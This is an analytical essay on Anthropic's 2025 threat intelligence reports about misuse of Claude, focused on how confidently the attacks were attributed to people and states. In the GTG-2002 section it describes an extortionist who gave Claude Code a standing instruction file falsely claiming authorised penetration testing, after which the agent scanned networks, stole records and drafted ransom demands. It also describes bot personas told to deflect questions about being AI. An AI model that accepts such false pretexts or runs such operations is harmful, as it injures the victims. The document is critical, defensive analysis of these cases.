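# Anthropic's 2025 threat intelligence reports and how they attribute misuse of Claude

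## What attribution means, and the March 2025 report on paid influence operations

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, employs investigators who look for customers using its products to do harm, ban them, and publish some of what they find. The large social media platforms and its competitor OpenAI do the same. Anthropic published three of these reports in 2025. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) has "March 2025" in its title but came out on 23 April, and it mainly covers a business that ran fake social media accounts for paying political clients. A longer report in August (Anthropic, 2025) described cases including an extortion campaign (GTG-2002), a ransomware seller (GTG-5004) and a romance-scam bot. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for actors it sees abusing AI. The November report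 covered a single espionage operation, which Anthropic attributed with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

In all three reports, Anthropic describes what someone did with Claude and, to varying degrees, judges who was responsible. Security analysts call that judgement "attribution". Anthropic bases its judgements on conversations that outsiders mostly do not have, so it matters exactly how much it claims in each case.

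### The ladder of attribution

The word "attribution" covers several judgements of very different difficulty. An investigator may first conclude that a set of accounts belongs together, for example because they share a server or send the same odd prompts. The next steps are to identify the person or group running the accounts, by real name or alias, then the country they work from, and finally a government that directed or paid for the work. Evidence for one of these conclusions does not automatically support the next. Somebody who writes prompts in Russian may work for the Russian state, for a contractor with several customers, or for nobody.

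The top rung, attribution to "an ultimately responsible party", also differs in kind. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, treats it separately because it raises legal, policy and political questions as well as factual ones. Lin adds that the type of attribution needed depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. A social network that wants to delete fake accounts can stop at the bottom rung, but a foreign ministry weighing sanctions needs to go higher. Some researchers want the lower rungs to count as findings in their own right. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes that analysts group related traces into one working hypothesis and wait for more evidence before naming a culprit.

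Analysts attach two measures to such judgements, which people often confuse. Likelihood is how probable something is, and confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement are. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The American intelligence standard, ICD 203, has a likelihood scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certainly" and a separate scale of low, moderate and high confidence. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* explains that analysts must not combine the two in one sentence. The security company Sophos reserves high confidence for judgements with consistent reporting from multiple sources, few gaps and little potential for deception, and it warns that even these can be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not sufficiently corroborated. The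 emphasis on multiple sources is a difficulty for Anthropic, because its best evidence is its own logs.

The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found that only some official public attributions of cyber operations mention evidence, and that governments gave a level of confidence or likelihood in just a few instances. It would be unfair to hold private companies to a standard that states don't routinely meet.

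The easiest evidence for organisations to share is the indicator of compromise, a technical trace that others can search for in their own systems. Rani and Shukla (2025), in *AURA*, list file hashes (short fingerprints that identify a file), internet addresses and domain names as typical examples. Investigators use them to reconstruct how an incident unfolded and to compare it with the habits of known hacking groups (ORF America, 2023). But indicators link events to each other more reliably than they link them to a person. Rani and Shukla note that static traces often fail to identify the culprit when attackers reuse tools or plant misleading clues, which is why researchers have turned towards patterns of behaviour. For an outside reader, the main value of an indicator is probably that people other than the accuser can look for it themselves.

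### What an AI company can see

An AI company has unusual access to evidence about its customers. It has their prompts and the model's answers, the details they gave when registering, the internet addresses they connected from and the hours they were active. People also tell chatbots things they would never post. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September 2026 report, describes Iranian propagandists who used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from, but then repeatedly named their own institutions and job roles to Claude.

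Anthropic sees little of what happens outside its own product. "Our visibility into these operations ends once it's live," it writes about influence operations. After that point, it relies on open-source research, other companies' data and press reports. It normally has no access to the networks of a hacker's victims, so it may know that a customer asked for a password-testing script without knowing whether the script ever found a working password. It also doesn't see the contract or bank transfer by which somebody hires the operator. Account data can also mislead, since criminals who use stolen access keys leave a trail that leads to the keys' legitimate owner.

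Anthropic finds its cases in several ways. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one of them, classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular kinds of rule-breaking as it happens. Classifiers work well on openly harmful requests but less well against a bot farm, because a friendly two-line reply about energy prices breaks no rule on its own.

Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations in bulk, is meant to fill that gap. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Clio*. A model notes the attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software converts the description of one attribute into a list of numbers and groups similar conversations with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster, and a further step sorts the clusters into a hierarchy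 that analysts can browse. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right categories 94% of the time.

For general research, Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts and removes those with private information. For safety work, Anthropic turns both filters off, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. In one such case, Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which users of many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff who investigated the accounts discovered a coordinated network and removed it.

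This is the lowest level of attribution. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio cannot definitively establish what a user intends, does not show what happens after a conversation, and does not support analysis by geography. It can suggest that a hundred accounts behave like one customer, but someone then has to identify that customer.

Hierarchical summarisation examines a single account in more depth. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a method in which a model condenses each exchange to a few hundred tokens (word fragments). A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together and writes a report on the overall pattern, citing particular exchanges so that a human reviewer can check the report against the originals. When staff compared the summaries of individual exchanges with the full text, they rated 96% accurate enough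 for judging harm and 98% complete enough.

Other cases begin outside the company. On its *Threat Intelligence* team page, Anthropic mentions intelligence partners and open sources alongside its own tools. It also makes attribution conditional: "Where the evidence allows, we work out who is behind the activity." For the April 2025 report, Anthropic credits Clio, hierarchical summarisation and classifiers, but doesn't say which of them found which case.

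### The influence-as-a-service operation

In the report's main case, an operator used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. Anthropic calls the business "influence-as-a-service" because the operator promoted political messages for whoever paid. Three Anthropic researchers, Ken Lebedev, Alex Moix and Jacob Klein, described how the operation worked in a longer companion report, which The Hacker News (2025) covered in some detail.

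Each account had a persona with a political alignment. The operator stored the personas in JSON files, a plain-text format with labelled fields, to track each one's attributes, past engagement and favourite themes. This kept each persona consistent across platforms and let the operator update many at once. Part of Claude's job was to write replies in each persona's voice and native language. It also wrote prompts for two image generators and evaluated the resulting images.

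The operator also had Claude look at posts by other accounts and choose whether a given persona should like, share, comment on or ignore them, according to the client's political aims. Anthropic considered this new. Earlier uses of AI in propaganda had mostly been about producing text. The news story *Anthropic finds alarming 'emerging trends' in Claude misuse report* (2025) says the accounts had instructions to respond with humour and sarcasm when people accused them of being bots, or tried to unmask the model by asking for a poem or a recipe.

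Anthropic reports that the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts and that none of their posts went viral. The operator seems not to have wanted virality, and preferred moderate opinions and long-lasting relationships. "Engaged with" could mean that real people replied, or only that a bot liked their posts, and Anthropic does not explain in its summary how it counted. Even so, the figure is more evidence of real-world effect than Anthropic has for the other three cases in the report, where it could not confirm any real-world success: a skilled developer collecting leaked passwords for security cameras, a recruitment scam aimed at job seekers in Eastern Europe, and a novice who built malware beyond their own ability.

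The researchers identified at least four campaigns. The Hacker News describes messages that

- promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation;
- stressed energy security to European audiences and cultural identity to Iranian ones;
- supported Albanian figures, and attacked opposition figures in a European country that goes unnamed;
- backed development projects and political figures in Kenya.

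These do not clearly correspond to four clients, and Anthropic did not say which messages were for which client. It said only that all the clients were outside the United States.

### What Anthropic said about the people behind it

Anthropic is fairly definite about the lower levels of attribution. It treats the accounts as one operation under one operator and calls the motive financial. Its wording varies a little, though. In one sentence it describes the operator as pushing the narratives of "their clients", while in another it says only that the activity "suggests a commercial service". The public summary does not give the operator's name, alias, nationality or language.

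On government involvement, Anthropic writes that the narratives are "consistent with what we expect from state affiliated campaigns" and continues, "however we have not confirmed this attribution." "Consistent with" means only that the evidence does not rule a hypothesis out, and the same evidence may fit several others. Praise for the Emirates as a business location is consistent with a government client, but also with a property developer, a trade association or a public relations agency trying to impress one of them. "State affiliated" is also looser than "state-sponsored", which would mean that a government directed or paid for the work. Because Anthropic names no particular state in the sentence and gives no confidence level or likelihood, "this attribution" refers to an attribution it never quite made.

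Read strictly, Anthropic's claim is that the content resembled the kind that governments buy. An investigator can reasonably record that, but it is easy to read too much into it. The *emerging trends* story said that the company "suspects" state affiliation and could not confirm it either way. The word "suspects" implies a belief about who was responsible, but Anthropic had described only a resemblance.

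The evidence doesn't identify the client here because a commercial firm stands between the client and the operation. When a government runs its own troll farm, the staff, location and tools all belong to the party that wants the message spread. With a commercial firm, the Claude account belongs to the firm, the connection data lead to its office or VPN, and the client may give instructions by telephone. Shared tools make attribution harder still, because the firm uses the same persona files and scripts for every customer, so technical traces link all the campaigns to the firm and none to a particular client. That leaves the content, which can show an analyst who might benefit from a campaign but not which of those parties paid for it.

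Anthropic made the same point in September 2026, when it wrote that hired firms give "plausible deniability" to those who commission the work. By then it had traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, and published the name, but it still could not confirm which customers had ordered the articles. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) recalls that Meta had earlier linked 510 Facebook and 32 Instagram accounts to an Israeli firm, STOIC. Naming the vendor is therefore possible and takes attribution one step further, but Anthropic did not publicly name one in April 2025.

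### What outsiders could do with the case

Anthropic described the operation's methods, themes and scale, but its summary names no client and contains no account names, web addresses or other indicators. The Hacker News, working from the longer report, also identified the operators only as "unknown threat actors". Anthropic said it had banned the accounts on its own service and fed the case into its detection systems, but the summary does not mention whether it passed the fake profiles' names to X or Meta. No platform or research group appears to have publicly identified the network since.

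That is unsurprising, given how such matching usually works. In November 2023, after Meta exposed networks from Russia, China and Iran, Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* followed up by looking at X, TikTok and Telegram. To do the same with Anthropic's case, a researcher would have to search two large platforms for a hundred accounts that post politely and express moderate opinions.

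The case is nonetheless listed as *Incident 1054* (2025) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The entry's five reports don't independently corroborate the case, because one is Anthropic's own post and the others are commentary and news coverage of it. One of the news items also cites another. The commentary is titled *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn't See Coming!*, where IOC is short for indicator of compromise. Prompts may well be good evidence of what an operator is doing, but their drawback as indicators is that only AI companies hold the logs in which to search for them.

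*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, takes the case as a reason to rethink how analysts measure impact. They usually use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six categories and rates an operation by how many platforms it reaches, whether it breaks into mainstream media, and whether it provokes a policy response or a call to violence. An operation that befriends people and avoids attention would score low even if it worked. The paper proposes also considering integration into communities, individual conversations between people and AI, and information inherent in the models. The argument seems right only as far as the description of the case goes, because outsiders can't measure how deeply this network was integrated into any community without the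 accounts.

### The contrast with OpenAI's "IBI" case

Sixteen months later, OpenAI published a case that outsiders could examine for themselves. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), dated 25 August, describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute (IBI), a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign of their origin.

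OpenAI named the institute, showed screenshots of its pages and identified Telegram channels such as "Lahme Ente" and "American Observer". It reported that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the IBI site were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. An article on migration, for instance, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. Another article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, which strongly suggests that it was machine-translated from one of them. Readers can check details like these without access to ChatGPT's logs.

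Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute's list of affiliates included at least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where Brandt works, and that none of them had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. Meta reviewed information from OpenAI and disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. It found that the operators had also tried to plant invented research papers on genuine academic sites. IBI issued an unsigned statement disputing coverage in Le Monde, but according to Brandt, the statement did not address UNICEF's denial.

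These checks show that the institute misrepresented its experts and partners. They are much weaker evidence that the people using the accounts were in Russia. That claim still rests largely on OpenAI's account data, with the translated phrase as a supporting clue. OpenAI wrote that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia" and did not name a government agency. It also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in Fortune, repeated OpenAI's description of the institute as the "core" of a Russian influence operation, which readers can easily take to mean an operation by the Russian state.

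IBI had a public brand and a website, so naming it revealed little, whereas publishing a list of a hundred personas might have exposed Anthropic's detection methods or mistakenly included a real person. Anthropic could still have released a few confirmed accounts, or told readers that X or Meta had confirmed them. Either would have let outsiders test the most basic attribution claim, on which every other judgement about the operator depends.

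## August 2025: the extortion campaign and the ransomware seller

Anthropic's second report, *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), came out on 27 August and contained more that outsiders could check than the first. It has seven pages on the case that made the headlines, in which a hacker stole organisations' data and threatened to publish it. Another three pages cover someone who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Almost everything a reader could check is in the pages on the ransomware seller.

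### What Claude did for the extortionist

The extortionist, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a computer as well as write programs. Claude therefore carried out much of the intrusion itself, whereas earlier criminals had mostly asked chatbots for advice. Anthropic calls this "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of online crime forums, objects to the term because most of what the model does is fairly basic programming.

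The hacker gave Claude a standing file of instructions, which described the hacker's preferred methods and falsely presented the user as an authorised tester checking networks under support contracts. Claude scanned thousands of the gateways that staff use to log in remotely, looking for weak ones. Inside a network, it identified the most important machines and collected login details. It also wrote malware and disguised it from security software. Then it extracted and sorted records, including medical files, bank details and export-controlled defence documents. Claude analysed the victims' finances to set a ransom, wrote a tailored note for each victim, and drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing individuals named in it.

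The hacker threatened to publish the victims' files instead of encrypting them. Anthropic puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin in one passage, but says in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000.

Anthropic concludes that a single operator can now have the impact of a whole criminal team. The case is better evidence for that conclusion than for the report's other main theme, that AI lets people with few skills commit sophisticated crimes. Someone who can write down their preferred intrusion methods for an assistant has probably carried out intrusions before.

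### Who GTG-2002 might be

Anthropic names no person, group or country and gives no confidence level. It refers to a single cybercriminal but does not explain how it ruled out several people sharing the accounts. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, gave the press slightly more detail, saying the campaign appeared to come from an individual hacker outside the United States, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers*.

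The report also includes an exhibit that reconstructs the instruction file, with a bracketed note that the hacker asked for communication in Russian. This is better evidence about the hacker than the language of a ransom note would be, because the hacker had to read Claude's replies but could have had Claude write a ransom note in a language the hacker didn't know. It is still weak evidence of where the hacker lives. Millions of people outside Russia speak Russian, and a hacker who expected investigators to read the file could have asked for Russian to mislead them and translated the answers.

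Two of Anthropic's later cases show that language and location are only loosely connected. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Russian speaker running a propaganda operation from Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. Anthropic attributed that operation to the Russian state, but it had a tip from outside investigators, who independently confirmed the identities of people in the network. In the other, an operator who was aligned with the Chinese government and knew no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants in a Syrian dialect of the language.

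The label "GTG-2002" doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic has not explained how it numbers actors. In the September 2026 report, two actors whose numbers begin with 2 are Russian, but so is one whose number begins with 0, and a Russian-speaking criminal has a number beginning with 5.

### Simulated exhibits

Anthropic labels the instruction file, the ransom note and the other exhibits in this case "simulated". It says on its website that its staff created the note as an illustration after analysing files from the real operation. Much of the text consists of bracketed descriptions in place of details.

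There are good reasons to publish reconstructions, since a genuine ransom note could identify the victim and a genuine instruction file could serve as a manual for other criminals. But a reconstruction can only illustrate Anthropic's findings, not corroborate them. For example, the exhibits contain misspellings such as "ammount" and "negotion". An investigator could look for the same mistakes in other ransom notes if the exhibits were original documents. Because they are reconstructions, an outsider can't tell whether the hacker, Claude or Anthropic's staff made the mistakes.

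### Seventeen organisations

In the full report, Anthropic describes the campaign as "potentially affecting at least 17 distinct organizations" in the previous month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. On its website, it wrote that the hacker "targeted" at least 17. Neither wording means the hacker got into all of them. Anthropic reports data stolen from a defence contractor, a financial institution and more than one healthcare provider, so at least four intrusions succeeded. One simulated exhibit has an entry for abandoned targets, so the hacker probably gave up on some others.

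Much of the press coverage was less careful. The Japan Times wrote that the scheme had "impacted" at least 17 organisations. Witts (2025), in the Expert Insights article *Anthropic*, wrote that one hacker "breached 17 companies". SC Media's *Anthropic’s Claude harnessed in data extortion scheme*, citing NBC News, described all of them as "compromised and extorted". *AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree Shows Why Regulation Cannot Wait*, by the American campaign group Public Citizen, used the case to argue for regulation and called the export-controlled defence documents "classified".

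Anthropic could have prevented some of this by publishing a breakdown. It must have known at least roughly how many organisations the hacker scanned, how many the hacker entered and how many ransom notes Claude wrote. It may not know how many victims paid, which Gizmodo reported was unclear. Gizmodo also wrote that the operation lasted more than three months. If so, and the figure of 17 covers only the last month, the total could be higher.

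Anthropic did not name the victims or publish indicators of compromise for the campaign. It wrote in the report that it had shared technical indicators with "key partners", and on its website that it had shared them with "relevant authorities". A hospital that did not receive the indicators could not search its own systems for them.

No organisation appears to have identified itself as a victim since then, and there is no sign of an independent analysis of the malware, an arrest or a criminal charge. Anthropic does not discuss the case again in the cyber operations chapter of its September 2026 report. The victims' silence is only weak evidence against Anthropic's account, because organisations often keep extortion quiet. A victim would also see a ransom note and some missing data, but would not know that Claude was involved unless somebody told them.

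### The ransomware seller

GTG-5004 advertised in public, so Anthropic could publish much more about it. The report names three forums where the seller had been active since at least January 2025, and gives the seller's own site and contact address. It reproduces sale posts, including the first offer, dated 17 January 2025, and does not label them as simulated. The basic ransomware cost $400, a full kit with a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller was offering ransomware-as-a-service, in which customers pay the developer for the software and carry out the attacks themselves.

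Someone with access to the forums could confirm the seller's existence, start date and prices, and could look for complaints from buyers or posts by the same person under an older name. Publishing these details revealed little that the seller had not already put online, as with the sham institute that OpenAI exposed in 2026.

The forum posts can't show that the seller used the Claude account that Anthropic banned. Anthropic doesn't explain how it connected the two, but it writes that the actor used Claude to market the ransomware as well as to develop it, so the conversations may have contained the sales text or the product names.

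Anthropic calls the seller "UK-based" and gives no reason or confidence level. It could have relied on internet addresses, a phone number, payment details, something the seller told Claude or information from the police. Some of these would be much weaker evidence than others, since a seller abroad could use a VPN to get a British internet address. If the label is right, the seller was within the jurisdiction of British police, and a prosecution would test most of Anthropic's account. There seems to have been no prosecution, and nobody outside Anthropic seems to have published an analysis of the ransomware.

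### Could the seller have done it without Claude?

Anthropic's strongest claim about GTG-5004 is that the seller lacked the skill to build the malware without Claude. In most of the report Anthropic hedges this claim, writing that the seller "does not appear capable" of implementing encryption or the more technical parts of the malware without Claude. It drops the hedge when it draws general lessons, referring to actors who "cannot independently implement basic encryption", and in the executive summary it says that ransomware would previously have required years of training. On its website, Anthropic writes that the seller "appears to have been dependent on AI", then states in the next sentence that without Claude the seller "could not implement or troubleshoot core malware components".

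A commenter on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant* (Schneier, 2025) called that last sentence "a very bold claim" and wondered whether the ransomware worked at all. Anthropic says, based on its own technical analysis, that the ransomware was capable, but reports no buyers and no attacks that used it.

Chat logs can be good evidence that a user does not understand their own code, for example if they paste in the same error message five times or cannot tell which of two suggested fixes makes sense. Anthropic's investigators may well have seen exchanges like that, but they published none for GTG-5004, real or simulated, although they did for the North Korean workers in the same report.

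It is much harder to tell from a log what the user could have done alone. Competent programmers also give Claude work they could do themselves, to save time. The log covers one account with one company, so it would miss code that the seller copied, bought, or got from a partner or another model. Anthropic describes early, middle and late phases of development but does not say when the seller began using Claude, so a reader can't tell whether the product on sale in January 2025 already depended on Claude.

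Without Claude, the seller might simply have repackaged somebody else's ransomware. Forum evidence suggests that this is a more realistic comparison than Anthropic's, which is with someone who spends years learning to write ransomware from scratch. Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 forum threads related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025 and closely read about 3,200 of them. They found that low-skilled users got little out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already in circulation, and that most of those who did benefit were already skilled.

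Forum posts are also incomplete evidence, since a seller who relies on Claude has no reason to tell customers. GTG-5004 may be an exception to the pattern. The published evidence makes it likely that the seller relied heavily on Claude, but it does not show that they needed Claude to make a saleable product.

IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a program that the company's researchers found in early 2026, after criminals had used it in a ransomware attack. IBM had the malware but not the logs, so it could only call the program "likely" AI-generated. The program has no known link to GTG-5004.

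AI-written code also makes malware harder to attribute. Investigators have used coding style to identify malware authors, but Anthropic points out in the GTG-5004 case that the style of AI-written code reflects the model. By September 2026, Anthropic had added that an attack's sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind it.

### The malware that reached VirusTotal

In a shorter case in the August report, Anthropic used Clio, its bulk-analysis tool, to find a Russian-speaking developer. Claude did most of the implementation, but Anthropic's "no-code malware" label is still odd, because Anthropic also says the developer has strong knowledge of Windows internals.

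Anthropic writes that samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with many antivirus programs, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The uploads came from Russia, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, which Anthropic reads as a sign of "potential active deployment". The developer, or someone working with them, may instead have uploaded the files to see whether antivirus programs would catch them. The country of an upload shows at most where the uploader was, and the uploader may be a victim, a researcher or the developer.

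This would have been the easiest of the criminal cases for outsiders to check. The files were already in a database that security researchers use every day, and a file fingerprint would have let them identify the samples without revealing anything about the developer's conversations. Anthropic did not publish fingerprints for these samples or for any other malware in the report.

### The fraud cases and a repeated page

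The report ends with four short fraud cases. One actor used Claude to build profiles of victims from stolen browsing data and showed off the results on a Russian-speaking forum. A Spanish speaker ran a shop for stolen credit cards. A Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users helped romance scammers write to their targets. The fourth case is a service that sold synthetic identities, which are false identities made up for fraud.

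Outsiders could look into the romance bot, since Anthropic names it and credits an independent researcher with the lead. Anthropic also relies more on language here than it did with GTG-2002, suggesting "potential Chinese operations" because the bot's messages and linked channels are mostly in Chinese. The language may be better evidence about the bot's customers than about its owner.

Because of an editing error, the synthetic identity case has one introductory sentence and then repeats the stolen-card case word for word, including its methods, impact and profile of the actor. The reader therefore learns only that somebody launched a synthetic identity service with Claude's help, not who did it or whether the same person ran the card shop. Another sentence, about refining "evasion techniques", appears both in the case of the Russian-speaking developer and in the case about browsing data,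 where it makes little sense. The page numbers in the table of contents are also one too high for all four fraud cases.

This suggests that nobody checked the last pages closely, though it doesn't show that Anthropic invented a case. Anthropic doesn't seem to have corrected those pages. Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of its announcement still links to the same PDF, and the announcement had no correction notice in late November 2026.

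### How outsiders reacted

Reviewers disagreed about how specific the report was. heise online's *Threat report* praised Anthropic for being specific and describing real events, where other AI companies offer theory or laboratory tests. Witts complained that Anthropic had shared neither details of the extortionist's custom malware nor the prompts that got past Claude's safety measures. Both have a point, because Anthropic describes the extortion in detail but gives technical readers almost nothing to examine. Witts's complaint about the prompts is weaker, because publishing them could have helped other criminals.

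Some experts whom journalists asked for comment accepted Anthropic's account without questioning it. In ITPro's *Anthropic admits hackers have 'weaponized' its tools*, Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, said that even relatively low-skilled people could now launch sophisticated attacks. Nivedita Murthy, a consultant at the security company Black Duck, said that Claude Code had "a wealth of information" about which organisations were vulnerable and gave it away freely. Anthropic, however, says that Claude found weak systems by scanning the internet for them.

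Geoff White, who co-presents the podcast The Lazarus Heist, was more sceptical. He told the BBC, in *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers*, that AI "isn't currently creating entirely new crimewaves" and that many ransomware intrusions still begin with phishing emails and known kinds of software flaw. His view fits what Hughes and colleagues found on the forums up to the end of 2025. It is also compatible with the GTG-2002 case, in which Claude helped the hacker apply familiar techniques faster.

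Another criticism, from an article excerpted in Briefly's *Crims laud Claude, use Anthropic's AI to plant ransomware*, was that banning accounts is like a game of whack-a-mole. Anthropic can ban an account without knowing who owns it, but the owner can then open another one or switch to a different company's model.

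## August 2025: the cases tied to North Korea and China

Three other cases in the August report involve North Korea or China. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false names, a North Korean hacking group opened accounts it never used, and a Chinese-speaking actor used Claude against targets in Vietnam. Anthropic gives no confidence level or GTG number for any of these attributions. It relied heavily on other investigators' findings in the two North Korean cases and drew its own conclusion from the actor's behaviour in the Vietnam case.

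### The North Korean job scheme

Sanctions make it hard for North Korea to earn money through ordinary trade, so its government has thousands of programmers take remote jobs with foreign companies. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, a June 2025 guide named after the company's label for these workers, describes the scheme. A worker, usually in North Korea, China or Russia, gets a stolen, rented or invented identity and builds matching profiles on sites such as LinkedIn. An accomplice in the employer's country, called a facilitator, helps the worker pass identity checks and receives the company laptop. The worker then controls the laptop from abroad, so the worker appears to be local. Facilitators often send the wages to the regime through front companies in China or cryptocurrency exchanges, according to Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025).

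The workers used Claude to invent work histories, tailor CVs, prepare for interviews, get help during coding tests, and do the work once hired. Anthropic classifies 61% of the activity as frontend development (the parts of a website or app that users see), 26% as general programming and scripting, 10% as interview preparation and 3% as backend development. It says about 80% of the use was "consistent with active employment", so most of it probably came from people who already had jobs.

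These figures are hard to interpret without a total. Anthropic mentions only "a large number of accounts". It does not give the period covered, the number of employers, or whether the percentages refer to conversations, messages or accounts. It also doesn't explain how it distinguished paid work from, say, building a sample project to impress a recruiter.

Anthropic makes a stronger claim about the employers in its website announcement than in the report. In the report, Anthropic says the workers were keeping jobs at Fortune 500 companies "according to public reporting". In the announcement, it says it "discovered" that North Korean operatives had been using Claude to get and keep such jobs, and doesn't mention the public reporting.

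### Where the North Korean label came from

Anthropic first found the accounts through "recent public reporting" and then more through private exchanges with other investigators. It doesn't name the reports or the investigators, or say which details matched. Usually an investigator obtains some of the workers' email or internet addresses, and other companies search their customer records for those addresses. In October 2024, for example, Microsoft found a public online repository containing workers' CVs, email accounts, server addresses and payment records.

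Anthropic borrowed the attribution, so it could draw on a much stronger case for state involvement than it could have made from chat logs. The US Department of Justice has indicted 14 North Koreans and says their government directs such IT workers and takes the money. The 14 allegedly worked for two North Korean-controlled companies in China and Russia, and some had orders to earn at least $10,000 a month, according to ITPro's *US charges 14 members of North Korean IT worker scam*. Indictments are only allegations, but in *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue* the department later reported guilty pleas from four Americans and a Ukrainian identity broker, though not from the North Korean workers themselves. Eleven governments also jointly monitor the UN sanctions on North Korea through the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team,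 whose report *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) has about forty pages on the workers.

This evidence shows that the scheme exists and who benefits, but not that a North Korean was behind each Claude account. Microsoft warns employers that someone who shows its listed warning signs is not necessarily North Korean. Flare and IBM X-Force's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat*, published in March 2026 and based partly on the workers' documents and browsing records, describes recruiters who interviewed outside job seekers and offered them American identities. Some candidates were confused when asked to adopt a more American name, which suggests that they did not know whom they would be working for. If such a recruit used Claude from a team's shared connection, the account could look North Korean.

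Investigators find it even harder to tell which part of the North Korean state a worker belongs to. Flare and IBM X-Force found that many ministries, party organisations and front companies run teams, and that investigators can rarely place an individual unless the worker makes a serious mistake. They link an internal website called "RB" to Ryonbong, a sanctioned company, with "a moderate level of confidence", while Anthropic's report gives no such guidance.

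Relying on another organization's attribution can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If Anthropic labels an account North Korean because of a partner's indicator, and another company then cites Anthropic as confirmation, both published attributions rest on the same piece of evidence.

### What the workers could do themselves

Anthropic also makes a claim about the workers' abilities, which needs different evidence. In one passage, it says they "do not appear to be able to write code" or communicate professionally without Claude. In another, it refers to operators who "cannot independently write basic code", and its announcement is similarly unhedged. Anthropic dropped the hedges from its claims about the ransomware seller GTG-5004 in the same way. It concludes that AI has removed a bottleneck for North Korea, which could previously deploy only as many workers as it could train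 at its elite universities.

The examples Anthropic publishes are simulated prompts. In them, users ask how to check whether the programming language Go is installed, what a standard database address means, how to use Outlook, and what someone means by the "first picnic of the season". A person who doesn't recognise a database address probably lacks some of the experience on their CV, but a competent web developer might well ask about Go on their first day using it. Anthropic does not say how common such questions were, and the usage percentages show only what people got help with, not whether they could have done it themselves.

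Most outside descriptions of the workers are more flattering. Microsoft calls them "highly skilled" and says some employers counted them among their most talented staff. *Six signs North Korea has agents in your company* (Barnhart, 2025) describes them as some of the highest-performing remote workers. In a US Department of Justice announcement, US Attorney Leah Foley said the regime had "trained and deployed" thousands of them.

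An employer's praise is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the employer sees the finished code and not how it was produced. In CyberScoop's *The North Korea worker problem is bigger than you think*, investigators at the security company DTEX describe several people sharing one employee's computer, in sessions that lasted six or seven days on average. Work credited to one very good programmer may therefore come from a team working in shifts, with or without a chatbot.

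The scheme's age is better evidence that many of its workers could code. Microsoft cites an indictment covering fraudulent work at 64 or more American companies from 2018 to 2024, so the scheme was running well before chatbots could do much programming. Anthropic accepts that the earlier workers had years of training. Its claim is about newer, untrained workers, but it publishes nothing about the users' education or when they joined the scheme.

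Flare and IBM X-Force provide the best independent test of Anthropic's claims, because they could see how some of the workers did their jobs. Their findings partly support those claims. Workers pasted tasks into Google Translate, asked ChatGPT for a solution, translated the answer, searched the web and submitted the code. Some did badly. One struggled with git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, and others were warned about their performance or lost their jobs.

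However, Flare and IBM X-Force also report that the state selects workers for mathematical ability from middle school onwards and sends them to elite institutions. The workers generally had at least moderate English and often wrote in English first, then translated their drafts into Korean to check them. Their organisation looked for experience with particular programming tools and rejected some recruits solely for poor English. It would have little reason to screen for these skills if AI had made both unnecessary.

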